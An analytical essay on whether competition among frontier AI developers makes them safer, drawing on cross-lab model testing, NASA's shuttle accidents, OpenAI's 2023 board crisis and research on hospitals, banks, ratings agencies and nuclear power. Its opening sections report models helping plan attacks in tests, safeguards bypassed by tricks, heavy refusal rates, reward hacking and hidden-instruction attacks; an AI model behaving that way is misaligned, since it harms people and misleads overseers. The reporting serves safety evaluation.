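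Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models and both found weaknesses, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*. In Anthropic's simulations, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped plan terrorist attacks and design biological weapons with little resistance. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions in a test for false statements, and that certain tricks got past Claude's safeguards more easily than those of OpenAI's models. The companies did more than criticise a rival, since Anthropic also concluded that OpenAI's o3 was better aligned than its own models.

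Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models came too late to stop a bad release, because the models were already public. Rivals could act as extra reviewers only if they tested models before release and the developer had to respond to what they found. Anthropic acknowledged that its methods might have put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage, particularly in tasks that used outside tools. A rival may know less than the developer about how to run a model properly.

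Competition also makes such cooperation fragile. iAfrica's *OpenAI and Anthropic Partner on Rare Joint Safety Tests* reports that Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to its models shortly after the tests, alleging that OpenAI had broken its terms of service by using Claude data for competitive purposes. Both companies still said they wanted to keep testing each other's models.

Rivals are most useful to one another when they have different weaknesses, and some of the differences are large. Gray Swan, an AI safety company, measured how often models exploit a loophole to get a high score without doing the task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that in results from December 2026, the rate was 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1 per cent for two of Anthropic's models, and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. But Google's larger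 Gemini 4 models did best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material they were processing. The developers could probably learn from one another, though an independent company, rather than a rival developer, revealed these gaps.

An AI used to test a rival's AI could also overlook the faults that both companies' systems share. Goel and colleagues found that AI judges give higher marks to models that make similar mistakes to their own, even after allowing for accuracy. In one case, a judge from Alibaba's Qwen family marked 71 per cent of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67 per cent of a Meta model's, although the Meta model had done better on a multiple-choice version of the questions, by 51 per cent to 41.

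### Rival teams inside one project

A single project could try to get the same benefits by setting some of its own teams against others. Companies already do this on a smaller scale. Google DeepMind has specialist teams that try to break its models' safeguards, and much of the industry's safety testing still happens inside the developers, as Kumari writes in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. Internal testers can examine a model throughout its training, and no competitor can cut off their access.

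Separate companies may also provide less variety than their number suggests. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between the errors of frontier models from different companies, and 0.40 between those of three Gemini models. In Kim and colleagues' data on 71 models, pairs from the same company agreed on wrong answers only about 2 percentage points more often than pairs from different companies, after adjusting for accuracy. By these measures, a merger would not make the companies' models much less independent in their errors.

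A project would still have to make its teams work differently. Hossain and colleagues trained two copies of one model that differed only in the random starting point of their training. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, while the average between different models in the same comparison was 0.24. Two teams that used the same data and methods might therefore repeat many of each other's mistakes. A project could get more independent checks by keeping some very different models as checkers, even weak ones. The correlation between the errors of frontier models and those of small open-weight models was only 0.07, and adding five small models to six frontier models raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. However, more independence did not guarantee a better vote, since GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right more often alone than all eleven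 models voting together.

The project's rules about who can release a system would matter more than how many teams it had. If any of five teams could release a system alone, the unilateralist's curse would be as strong as it is among five companies. If two teams had to agree, or all five voted, the project could prevent many mistakes that separate companies would make. Separate companies could adopt the same rules, but each would have to give its competitors power over its releases.

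Internal rivals are limited by answering to the same leaders, who can overrule a team, cut its budget or replace its head. The teams may also all believe what their leaders want to believe. Sah and Stiglitz find in *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems* (1986) that the quality of managers varies more over time when the power to appoint them is more centralised. A project with excellent leaders might therefore have excellent internal critics, but lose them when the leaders change.

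A separate organisation can disclose a problem without the permission of a project's leaders. Hugging Face, for example, disclosed the July 2026 attack before OpenAI had traced it to its own agents. A team inside a single project could do the same only if the project's leaders could not revoke its right to publish its findings.

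## How do leaders decide when no rival can punish their errors?

A frontier developer without competitors could make poor decisions for years and still keep its customers and staff, because they would have no rival to move to. No such developer exists, but researchers have studied firms with little competition, chief executives whose colleagues have little power to overrule them, and public agencies that ran the only programme of its kind.

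### Competition and everyday management

In *Measuring and Explaining Management Practices Across Firms and Countries*, Bloom and van Reenen (2007) surveyed 732 medium-sized manufacturers in the United States, France, Germany and the UK. Interviewers asked managers how they tracked production, set targets and promoted people, then scored the answers on 18 practices. Firms with higher scores were more productive, more profitable and more likely to survive.

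Bloom and van Reenen found that bad management was more common where competition was weak and where a family had handed control of the firm to the eldest son. In both cases, leaders can keep their positions without being good at the job. They estimated that the two conditions together accounted for about half of the long tail of very badly managed firms.

The survey could not establish that competition improves managers, because competition might instead drive badly managed firms out of business, or a third factor might affect both competition and management. Bloom, Propper and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Competition on Management Quality*, came closer to isolating the effect of competition by studying English public hospitals. The government decides which of these hospitals open and close, and it rarely closes one where the governing party expects a tight election. Politically marginal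 areas therefore have more hospitals, for a reason that has little to do with management quality.

Having one more rival nearby raised a hospital's management score by about 0.4 standard deviations, and patients did better too. That gain would move a hospital from the middle of the ranking to above about 66 per cent of the others.

Better management also seems to cause better results. In a randomised experiment, economists gave some Indian textile manufacturers free consulting on the practices in the survey. An improvement in management of one standard deviation raised productivity by about 10 per cent, and the manufacturers were still using about half of the new practices several years later.

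These findings are good evidence against sheltering a developer from all competition, but they concern ordinary competence. The government fixed English hospitals' prices, so they had to attract patients with better care. AI companies also compete on speed, and a company that scores well on targets and monitoring may just be better at meeting a dangerous deadline.

### Chief executives with few checks

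Some leaders have rivals outside the company but hardly any inside it. In *Powerful CEOs and Their Impact on Corporate Performance*, Adams, Almeida and Ferreira (2005) studied 336 large American companies from 1992 to 1999. They expected powerful chief executives to produce more extreme results, good and bad, because nobody would make them compromise. The idea comes from Sah and Stiglitz's work on hierarchies and polyarchies.

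The study measured a chief executive's power by whether he or she had founded the company, was the only manager on the board, or also held the other top titles. Founders made the clearest difference. A typical company's monthly share return differed by 6.5 percentage points from what the market's movement would predict, and this gap was 18.5 per cent larger under a founder. Founder-led companies' returns also varied about 22 per cent more over time. When the chief executive was the only manager on the board, the gap was 4.6 per cent larger. The effects appeared only in industries where managers have a lot of freedom, and frontier AI is surely one of these.

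Powerful chief executives did not do clearly worse on average. Founders' companies earned a return on assets 1.7 percentage points higher than others, after adjusting for size, age and other characteristics. This probably overstates how well founders did, because the sample included only companies that were among the 500 largest in 1998 and would miss any founder who had ruined a company before then. Tuck School of Business' *The Case for Powerful CEOs* describes later research by Gordon Phillips, who found that powerful chief executives are more likely to succeed in markets where products change quickly. That description also seems to fit AI, but success here means success for shareholders.

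#### Why variance matters

Shareholders who invest in many companies can tolerate erratic leaders because gains at some companies can offset losses at others, and they cannot lose more than they paid for their shares. People affected by an AI catastrophe have no such protection, since later successes cannot make up for an irreversible disaster.

Suppose that two leaders make equally good decisions on average, but the quality of one leader's decisions varies 22 per cent more. Assume also that quality follows a bell curve, and that a decision is disastrous if its quality is at least three of the steadier leader's standard deviations below the average. The 22 per cent figure comes from share returns and only illustrates the size of the effect.

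| | Steadier leader | More erratic leader |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that one decision is disastrous | 0.13% | 0.70% |
| Chance of at least one disaster in 100 decisions | 13% | 50% |

The erratic leader is five times as likely to cause a disaster with any one decision. To bring that risk back down, the leader's average decision quality would have to rise by 0.66 of a standard deviation, which is more than the hospitals gained from an extra rival. A developer with a better-than-average chief executive could therefore still be more dangerous than one run by a steady but unexceptional committee.

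Adding competitors does not solve this problem if each has a powerful founder, because every founder is another person who can make extreme decisions. A single project under a powerful leader would have fewer such people, but there would be no rival to offer an alternative when that leader was wrong.

### Groupthink

A committee is steadier only if its members say what they think. In 1972, the psychologist Irving Janis used the word "groupthink" for what happens when members of a close-knit group want to agree so much that they stop judging their options realistically. According to a summary in The Psychologist, he thought such groups consider few alternatives, ignore new information about the risks of their choice, make little use of experts and prepare no contingency plans. One of his main examples was President Kennedy's decision to support the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba.

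Janis relied on case studies, which are a poor test of this theory. A researcher who knows a decision ended badly can usually find someone who kept quiet about a doubt, but groups that decided well may have had silent doubters too.

Experiments have given groupthink theory little support. *Twenty Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research* reports fewer than two dozen empirical studies in the theory's first 25 years, and Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues (1992) called the evidence "at best, mixed". Callaway and Esser (1984), in *Groupthink*, found that very close-knit groups without good procedures tended to make the worst decisions, as Janis would expect. But moderately close-knit groups made the best ones, and the pattern emerged only after the researchers redrew their categories of closeness. Rose (2011), in *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory*, counts 24 variables in the model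 and finds that researchers have adequately tested only a few.

The evidence is somewhat better for a narrower claim, that leaders encourage groupthink when they promote their own solution. In *Testing the groupthink model*, Richardson Ahlfinger and Esser (2001) found that groups with such leaders discussed fewer facts, decided faster and showed more symptoms of groupthink than groups whose leaders did not promote a solution. A powerful founder who announces a release date before asking for objections may therefore hear fewer of them, though the experiment lasted a single session and had no real stakes.

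Janis listed an outside threat among the causes of groupthink, so a team that believes it is racing China or another company might be as prone to it as a team with no rival.

### Challenger and Columbia

NASA, the American space agency, had no commercial rival at home when it lost two space shuttles and fourteen astronauts. Europe's Ariane rocket competed with the shuttle to launch satellites, but no other American organisation flew people into space.

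The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986 because rubber seals in one of its booster rockets had failed in cold weather. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had advised against launching below 53°F (12°C). NASA managers disputed the advice, and Thiokol's managers then withdrew it over their engineers' objections. The Rogers Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the accident, concluded that they did so to accommodate NASA, a major customer.

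Hot gas had damaged the seals on several earlier flights. Each time, the shuttle returned safely, and managers came to accept the damage. The sociologist Diane Vaughan later called this process the "normalisation of deviance". Each small departure from the design became the standard for judging the next, so no one had to break a rule.

A run of safe flights was weak evidence of safety. According to the physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the commission, NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 and its engineers put it at about 1 in 100. The shuttle eventually flew 135 times and crashed twice, or once in 68 flights. With odds like that, the chance of completing the first 24 flights safely was

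$$\left(\tfrac{67}{68}\right)^{24}\approx 70\%$$

NASA flew nine shuttle missions in 1985 and planned to reach 24 a year by 1990, partly because of the shuttle's monopoly. The Rogers Commission found that the country's reliance on the shuttle as its main launcher had created relentless pressure to fly more often, and it recommended against depending on a single launch system again. A single AI project could face similar pressure, because a delay to its next model would disappoint every hospital, army and company waiting for it.

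The commission also recommended a safety office reporting directly to the head of NASA, independent oversight of the new booster design, and a flight rate that matched NASA's resources.

Seventeen years later, *Columbia* broke up on its way back to Earth. Foam from the fuel tank had hit the left wing during launch. Foam had come off on many earlier flights, and managers now saw it as a maintenance problem. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers asked for images of the wing, but managers cancelled the request. The programme was also trying to meet a February 2004 deadline for a new section of the International Space Station.

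The Columbia Accident Investigation Board blamed NASA's organisation as much as the foam strike for the loss of the shuttle. It found that NASA's safety staff still depended on funding from the programmes they were supposed to check. The board recommended an independent technical authority that would control the safety requirements, approve every exception to them, and have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

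The accidents show that schedule pressure can exist without commercial competition, because it can also come from politicians, customers and an agency's own promises. It is unclear whether a rival would have made NASA safer, because a competitor might have taken some of the demand for launches or given managers another reason to fly on time.

### Dangerous work with few accidents

In the 1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying organisations that did dangerous work with surprisingly few serious accidents. They observed American aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power station, and called them "high-reliability organisations". None had a close commercial competitor.

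The researchers attributed the good records to everyday working practices. Staff report their own mistakes without expecting punishment, rehearse emergencies, and treat a near miss as a warning. In a crisis, decisions pass to whoever knows most about the problem, whatever their rank. On an aircraft carrier, even a junior sailor who sees something wrong on the flight deck can stop a landing.

The Columbia investigators compared NASA with the US Navy's submarine programme. After the submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard, the Navy introduced strict certification of every part that keeps water out, and separated the people who certify a submarine from those responsible for delivering it on time. No submarine certified under this system has sunk. The Navy and NASA had equally little commercial competition, so something else must explain the difference in their records, plausibly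 independent certification.

Critics doubt how much such practices can achieve. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in 1984 that accidents are inevitable in systems that have parts interacting in complicated ways and leave little time to intervene. The political scientist Scott Sagan later documented near-accidents with American nuclear weapons and found that secrecy and loyalty had kept the military from learning from them. The Berkeley researchers had also chosen organisations already known for safety, so they could not tell how many others had followed the same practices and failed.

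AI developers would find these practices harder to copy. A carrier crew lands aircraft thousands of times and knows what a normal landing looks like, while each frontier model may fail in a way no earlier one did. But staff at an AI company could still report near misses, and a safety team could have the power to stop a release.

### Who can overrule the founders?

Several leading AI companies have powerful founders. Mark Zuckerberg has controlled a majority of Meta's votes since it went public in 2012, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold about half of the votes at Alphabet, Google's parent. Anthropic's seven co-founders will have to agree among themselves to use their special share, which should make their decisions less erratic than one person's. But a small group that has worked together for years also resembles the close-knit groups that worried Janis.

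OpenAI and Anthropic are public-benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' profits, the interests of other people the company affects, and a stated public purpose. This gives directors legal protection if they choose safety over profit, but does little to make them choose it, since under Delaware law only shareholders can sue them for getting the balance wrong.

Anthropic's trust goes further because trustees without shares choose most of the directors, but those directors still need to know what is happening inside the company. Adams and colleagues found that company results were just as variable whether or not the chief executive helped choose the directors. They suggest that outside directors have limited influence either way, because they depend on the chief executive for information.

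Safety staff can see more, but they seldom make the final decision. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its internal safety group, much as NASA's managers could set aside engineers' warnings. Since September 2024, OpenAI has also had a safety committee of directors with the power to delay a release. That power is closer to what the Columbia investigators wanted, but the committee's members are part-time and rely largely on information from the company's staff.

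### The OpenAI board crisis of November 2023

OpenAI's original structure gave its directors unusual freedom from commercial pressure. A non-profit controlled the business. The directors owed their duty to the non-profit's mission rather than to investors, and no shareholder could vote them out.

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with the board but giving almost no further explanation. Greg Brockman, the company's president, resigned the same day. Three days later, Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. The signers included Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had removed him. Altman returned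 within five days, and most of the directors who had voted against him left.

Competition limited what the board could do. The employees' threat to leave for Microsoft was believable because Microsoft had the money, the computing power and the right to use OpenAI's technology that they needed to continue much the same work. Customers also had alternatives, and The Information reported that more than 100 of them contacted Anthropic during the crisis. The directors could have kept Altman out, but they might have been left with hardly any staff.

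The directors made things worse by not giving staff and Microsoft convincing reasons for their decision. Fewer people might have threatened to leave if they had. Employees also had money at stake, because the crisis put in doubt a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at $86 billion.

There is little evidence that the crisis was a fight over safety, though it is often described as one. A law firm hired by OpenAI to investigate concluded in March 2024 that the board had acted because it no longer trusted Altman, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The firm also found that his conduct had not required his removal. Helen Toner, one of the departing directors, later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. If so, the directors had the same trouble getting information that Adams and colleagues describe.

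In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public-benefit corporation in which the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held about 26 per cent. The foundation kept the right to appoint and remove the business's directors, but at first the two boards had almost the same members, including Altman. Directors still have the formal power to dismiss him, but using it may be harder than in 2023, because employees and investors now hold ordinary shares in a far more valuable company and would lose more if its leadership collapsed.

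Directors of a single project could have held out longer, because staff who wanted to build frontier AI would have had no other employer. That would help a board whether or not it was right about its chief executive. Being able to leave gives staff more power to get what most of them want. In 2023 most of OpenAI's staff wanted Altman back, and in August 2026 the risk of losing researchers may have encouraged the company to pause.

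## What happened in other industries?

Economists have studied how competition affects safety or quality in hospitals, banks, credit ratings, vehicle testing, science, nuclear power and aviation. Competition seems to have helped in some of these industries and done harm in others. Much of the difference depends on whether buyers can judge how safe or good a product is, and whether outsiders bear the harm when it fails.

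Competition rewards a careful company only if buyers can judge safety and would suffer from an accident themselves. If outsiders bear the harm, buyers may even prefer the less safe product.

| Industry | Can the buyer judge safety or quality? | Who bears most of the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| English hospitals, 1990s | Hardly | Patients |
| English hospitals from 2006 | Partly, with a doctor's help | Patients |
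| Banks | Hardly, and insured depositors have little reason to try | Deposit insurers, taxpayers and other businesses |
| Credit ratings | Yes, but the buyer wants a favourable rating | Investors |
| Vehicle emissions tests | Yes, but the buyer wants to pass | People who breathe the air |
| Protein structures | Other scientists can, after publication | Scientists who rely on the structure |
| Nuclear power | No, because all electricity is alike | People near the reactor |
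| Aviation | Passengers hardly can, airlines partly can | Passengers and crew |

### English hospitals, before and after 2006

English hospitals offer an unusually good comparison because the National Health Service (NHS) introduced competition twice, under different rules.

In 1991, the government made public hospitals compete for contracts from local health authorities, which negotiated prices with them but knew very little about the quality of care. The government promoted competition until 1995, played it down for two years and then discouraged it. *Competition and Quality* (Propper, Burgess and Gossage, 2003) used these changes to check whether death rates in competitive areas followed the policy. It measured quality by the share of heart-attack patients who died, and competition by the number of other hospitals within 30 minutes' drive.

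Propper and colleagues found that competition between hospitals made heart-attack care worse but shortened waiting times. This is probably because health authorities could see how long patients waited but not how well hospitals treated them. The researchers conclude that hospitals facing competition cut the aspects of quality that nobody was measuring.

The main problem with this result is that the competition may have been too weak to have much effect. *Does Hospital Competition Save Lives?* (Cooper, Gibbons and colleagues, 2011) reports a near-consensus that the 1990s market never gave hospitals strong financial reasons to change. If so, something else may have raised death rates in the competitive areas. But even mild pressure may have been enough to make hospitals shift effort from treating heart attacks to shortening waiting lists.

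Under the 2006 reform, the government set a fixed price for almost every treatment, and family doctors had to offer patients a choice of five hospitals for planned care. A booking system showed waiting times, and from 2007 a public website published death and infection rates. With prices fixed, hospitals had to compete on quality.

*Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2011) compared English hospitals before the reform, in 2003, and after it, in 2007. The reform covered all of England, but a London hospital had many more rivals within its patients' reach than one in a rural county. A hospital whose market was 10 per cent less concentrated, by the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, had a heart-attack death rate 2.46 per cent lower after the reform. The average rate was 13.2 per cent, so this is about a third of a percentage point, or roughly one life a year at a typical hospital.

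Before the reform, death rates were higher where hospitals had more rivals, but afterwards they were lower there. Hospitals in competitive areas also sent patients home slightly sooner, without spending more. Gaynor and colleagues ran the same comparison between 2001 and 2003, before the reform began, and found no effect. This makes it less likely that hospitals in competitive areas were improving faster anyway.

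Cooper and colleagues reached a similar result by another method. After mid-2006, the death rate among heart-attack patients fell faster in areas with more competition, by an extra 0.31 percentage points a year for each additional standard deviation of competition. That is a useful gain, given an average death rate of 13.8 per cent.

An ambulance usually takes heart-attack patients to the nearest hospital, so they do not choose where they are treated. This makes their death rate a fairer measure, because a hospital cannot lower it by attracting healthier patients. But it also means competition for hip operations can save heart-attack patients only indirectly, by improving how the whole hospital works. This is plausible, given the earlier finding that an extra rival improved hospital management.

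The Health Foundation, a British charity, published a sceptical commentary on both studies. It argues that hospital records do not always identify heart attacks reliably, and that the usual adjustments may not fully account for how ill patients were. It considers the benefit of competition marginal at best, and too small to justify a title like "Death by Market Power".

#### Why the price matters

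Fixed prices improve quality only if they are high enough. Suppose the government pays £5,000 for an operation that costs £4,500. The hospital gains £500 from each extra patient, so it might spend another £100 per patient on better care if this attracted enough of them. If the operation costs £5,500, the hospital loses £500 on each extra patient and has a financial reason to attract fewer.

Some of the evidence fits this account. *The Impact of Hospital Competition on the Quality of Care in Europe*, a review of research, describes a study by Moscelli and colleagues, which found that the 2006 reform reduced the quality of hip and knee replacements where public hospitals faced more competition. They attribute the decline to fixed prices, which left hospitals with larger losses on these operations than on heart bypasses, where they found no clear effect on quality. In Los Angeles, Gowrisankaran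 and Town found that competition for elderly heart-attack patients was associated with more deaths, which they attributed to low payments from Medicare, the public insurer.

Researchers disagree even about how the 2006 reform affected heart bypass patients. *Hospital competition and patient choice can improve healthcare quality*, by Gaynor, Propper and Seiler, reports that it saved lives, in contrast to the findings of Moscelli and colleagues.

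AI companies set their own prices, as English hospitals did in the 1990s, and their customers cannot easily judge safety testing. The 1990s reform is therefore the closer comparison for dangers that customers cannot see, while the later reform resembles competition over everyday reliability. If independent testers published comparable safety results for every model, as the NHS website did for hospitals, companies would have more reason to compete on safety. But the results would have to cover the dangers that matter, or companies might improve their published scores at the expense of everything else, as hospitals apparently did in the 1990s.

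### Banks with something to lose

Bank customers are also poor judges of safety. Depositors seldom know how risky their bank's loans are, and those whose savings are insured have little reason to find out. Economists have therefore asked whether banks limit their own risk-taking, and whether competition makes them less likely to do so.

Michael Keeley (1990) argued in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* that American banks had once been careful because they had valuable charters, or licences, to lose. The government had restricted who could open a bank and where, so a charter promised years of easy profits. As the restrictions weakened, competition reduced those profits, and banks had less reason to be careful.

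The argument is easiest to follow with invented numbers. A bank can make safe loans and earn 10, or risky loans that earn 20 with an 80 per cent chance and otherwise ruin it. If the bank survives, it keeps a charter worth $V$. Safe loans are better for the bank if

$$10+V>0.8\,(20+V) \quad\Rightarrow\quad V>30$$

A bank with a charter worth 50 will lend safely, but the same bank will gamble if new competitors reduce the charter's value to 20. The deposit insurer pays depositors if the gamble fails, so they don't demand higher interest for the risk.

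Keeley studied large American banking groups in the 1970s and 1980s. Those with more market power held more capital to absorb losses and paid less interest on large uninsured deposits, which suggests that depositors thought these banks were safer. But he measured market power by how much a bank's market value exceeded the book value of its assets, and a well-run bank may score highly on this measure even in a competitive market.

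John Boyd and Gianni De Nicolò replied in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited* (2005) that Keeley's argument leaves out the borrowers. A bank without competitors charges higher interest, which can push borrowers into riskier projects. Suppose a business borrows 100. It can invest in a safe project that returns 130, or a risky one that returns 150 half the time and nothing otherwise. If the risky project fails, the business goes bankrupt and does not repay the loan.

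| Interest rate | Business's expected profit, safe project | Business's expected profit, risky project |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 24 | 22 |
| 14% | 16 | 18 |

The business chooses the safe project at an interest rate of 6 per cent and the risky one at 14 per cent. Competition between banks would therefore make their loans safer by lowering interest rates.

*Does Competition Reduce the Risk of Bank Failure?* (David Martinez-Miera and Rafael Repullo, 2010) combines two opposing effects of competition between banks. Competition lowers loan rates, which makes each borrower less likely to default. But borrowers do not all default together, so a bank uses the interest from those who pay to cover its losses on those who don't, and lower rates reduce that interest. In the model, adding banks to a monopolised market can make failure less likely at first, because the fall in defaults outweighs the lost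 interest. When there are already many banks, the lost interest matters more, and further competition makes failure more likely.

The data do not clearly favour any of these theories. In *Bank Competition and Financial Stability* (2016), Diana Zigraiova and Tomas Havranek collected 598 estimates from 31 studies and found little relationship between competition and stability, even after correcting for journals' preference for striking results. The estimates depended partly on how researchers measured competition and stability. Competition may still matter, because an average near zero could result from a U-shaped relationship, in which more competition makes some markets safer and others more dangerous.

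Keeley's argument applies to a developer deciding whether to gamble on a dangerous system. Anthropic was worth about $2 trillion when it listed, so its owners would lose a great deal if a disaster destroyed the company. But a large valuation encourages caution only if the company can be cautious without losing it. A bank that lent safely kept its charter, but if investors value an AI company because they expect it to stay at the frontier, a long pause could destroy much of the value that a disaster would.

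Boyd and De Nicolò's argument applies less well to AI, because a higher price for using a model does not obviously push customers into more dangerous uses.

### Judges who need customers

Companies also sell judgements about safety. Credit-rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay, and garages test whether cars meet pollution limits. Both are paid by the customers they judge, who usually want a generous judgement more than an accurate one.

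Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated credit ratings for most of their history. Then a third agency, Fitch, grew quickly through new management and mergers. In the median industry, Fitch's share of company bond ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) compares industries where Fitch grew faster with those where it grew more slowly to see how the two older agencies responded.

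Where Fitch had a larger share, the older agencies gave higher ratings, and the ratings told investors less about what bonds were worth. They also became worse at predicting which companies would fail to repay. In one of Becker and Milbourn's calculations, Standard & Poor's ratings separated risky from safe companies much better when Fitch's share was small:

| Fitch's market share | How many times as likely a low-rated company was to default within three years as a highly rated one |
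|---|---|
| Low (25th percentile) | 7.7 |
| High (75th percentile) | 2.2 |

One explanation resembles Keeley's account of banks. A rating agency stays honest because a good reputation will bring it business for years. A new competitor takes some of that future business, so the reputation is worth less and the agency is more tempted to please today's customer. Investors discover poor ratings slowly, because few companies default and the defaults may come years later.

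Fitch's growth was not random, however, and Fitch may have grown most in industries where default was hard to predict anyway. Becker and Milbourn report that ordinary accounting figures predicted default just as well in those industries. They also got similar results when they used Fitch's 1995 market share, which later events could not have influenced, to predict its later growth.

Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, re-examined Fitch's growth and allowed for unobserved differences between industries. They found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings, which weakens Becker and Milbourn's evidence that competition inflated company ratings.

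The type of competitor may also matter. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* studies government debt ratings from 2000 to 2016. Moody's and Standard & Poor's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ones after a smaller agency, DBRS, did. The study also finds that pressure from regulators weakened agencies' tendency to inflate ratings to win customers.

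#### Garages that pass dirty cars

Customers' interests conflict with outsiders' especially clearly in vehicle emissions testing. A driver whose dirty car passes avoids paying for the repairs required after a failed test, but the pollution harms mostly other people.

Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million vehicle tests at more than 11,000 garages in New York State. Garages with more competitors nearby passed cars at considerably higher rates. They were also more likely to lose a customer whose car they had failed, presumably because the driver could easily go elsewhere next time. The state limited what garages could charge, so leniency was one of the few ways they could compete.

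High pass rates don't prove that garages cheated. The researchers could not watch the tests, and areas with many garages might also have cleaner or better-maintained cars. But cleaner cars don't easily explain the pattern of lost customers, and the risk of losing customers would pressure even an honest garage to be lenient.

Fixed prices had the opposite effect in English hospitals because patients wanted better treatment, whereas drivers in New York wanted worse testing. Competition gave both groups more of what they wanted. Removing competition can also harm outsiders, as it did when European carmakers agreed not to compete on cleaning exhaust gases.

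The same conflict of interest arises when AI developers hire outside organisations to test their models. If a developer can choose among many testers and keep unfavourable results private, a strict tester may lose its contracts to a lenient one. To avoid this, a regulator could assign testers to developers, or a common fund could pay the testers. None of this depends much on the number of frontier developers, since a single developer could choose among many testers, and many competing developers could share one independent tester.

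### Races to solve protein structures

Scientists also compete, mainly for the credit that goes to whoever publishes a discovery first. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) studied structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. They deposit their findings in a public database, the Protein Data Bank, which records objective measures of how well each proposed structure fits the experimental data. Few other fields let researchers measure the quality of a piece of work separately from its importance.

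Hill and Stein first estimated how important each protein structure looked before anyone solved it. They used facts scientists would have known at the time, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it, to predict how often others would cite the result. They then compared structures at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with structures at the 10th.

The more promising structures were 60 per cent more likely to involve a race between teams. Scientists finished them more than two months sooner, but the quality of the work was about 0.7 standard deviations lower, enough to move a structure from the middle of the quality ranking to around the bottom quarter.

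Hill and Stein tested whether the structures of important proteins were of poorer quality because those proteins are harder to solve. They looked at publicly funded groups whose task was to solve a wide variety of structures for everyone's use. These groups had less reason to race, because only about 20 per cent of their structures ever appeared in journals, compared with more than 80 per cent of other scientists' structures. The quality of their work on important proteins suffered less than that of other scientists, whereas it should have suffered just as much if difficulty explained the poor quality.

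In an experiment, they also asked researchers from several fields about hypothetical projects. Those who read that a project was very competitive said they would work faster and make fewer quality checks. People do not always behave as they say they would in a survey, but the answers support the same explanation as the database does.

Most of the lost quality eventually returned, because other teams later solved the same structures better. Repeating a typical structure costs about $120,000, which is more than it would have cost for the first team to take its time. Hill and Stein estimate that scientists have spent between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971 on improving work that racing had made worse.

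Protein structure research is the closest of these cases to a race between frontier developers. Both involve skilled researchers, secrecy about progress and a large reward for finishing first. The most valuable AI systems would also attract the most intense races, and they may be the most dangerous ones to rush. But the comparison understates how hard mistakes in AI could be to fix. A later team can replace a bad protein structure but may not be able to undo the release of a dangerous system.

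The publicly funded groups were more careful because they had a different goal. They were not a monopoly, and other scientists could still compete with them and check their work. Their example therefore doesn't clearly support a single government AI project. A government project founded to beat China would also have a reason to race that these groups did not have.

### Nuclear reactors after deregulation

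Until the late 1990s, most American nuclear reactors belonged to utilities whose prices the government regulated. These utilities could usually recover their costs from customers. Many states then opened their electricity markets, and utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to companies that had to compete on price. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money.

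Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared nuclear reactors that were sold with those that stayed under price regulation. After the sales, the reactors that now faced competition had fewer unplanned power changes of the kind that follow a malfunction, fewer fires and fewer serious penalties from the regulator, and their workers received less radiation. Davis and Wolfram, whom Hausman cites, found that the sold reactors also ran more of the time, with output rising by about 10 percentage points. More running time would normally give more opportunities for something to go wrong.

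Hausman's explanation is that safety problems became more expensive for the owner. A reactor costs a lot to build but little to run, so its owner loses a lot of money when it stops. If a 1,000-megawatt reactor earned an operating profit of $20 per megawatt-hour, a 30-day shutdown would cost its owner $14.4 million before any repairs. A regulated utility could pass much of that cost on to customers, so it had less reason to prevent the shutdown.

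The size of the improvement is in doubt. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai corrected what they considered errors in the data and methods, and found much smaller effects on emergency shutdowns. The effect was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) replied in *Comment*. The most cautious reading is that deregulation did not obviously make reactors less safe and may have made them safer.

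It is also unclear how much of any improvement came from competition. Davis and Wolfram (2012), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, point out that the sales concentrated the industry until three companies controlled a third of American nuclear capacity. A utility with one reactor often sold it to a company that ran many and could move experienced staff and good methods between them. Supporters of either competition or concentration can therefore cite any improvement as evidence, by crediting the new market or the new owners.

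A company protected from competition can cut corners too. MacAvoy and Rosenthal's *Corporate Profit and Nuclear Safety* describes Northeast Utilities, a nuclear operator whose managers set increasingly tight budgets even though it was still a price-regulated utility. In the ten years before regulators forced a shutdown, the company's profits, share price and executive pay rose while its operational failures became more severe.

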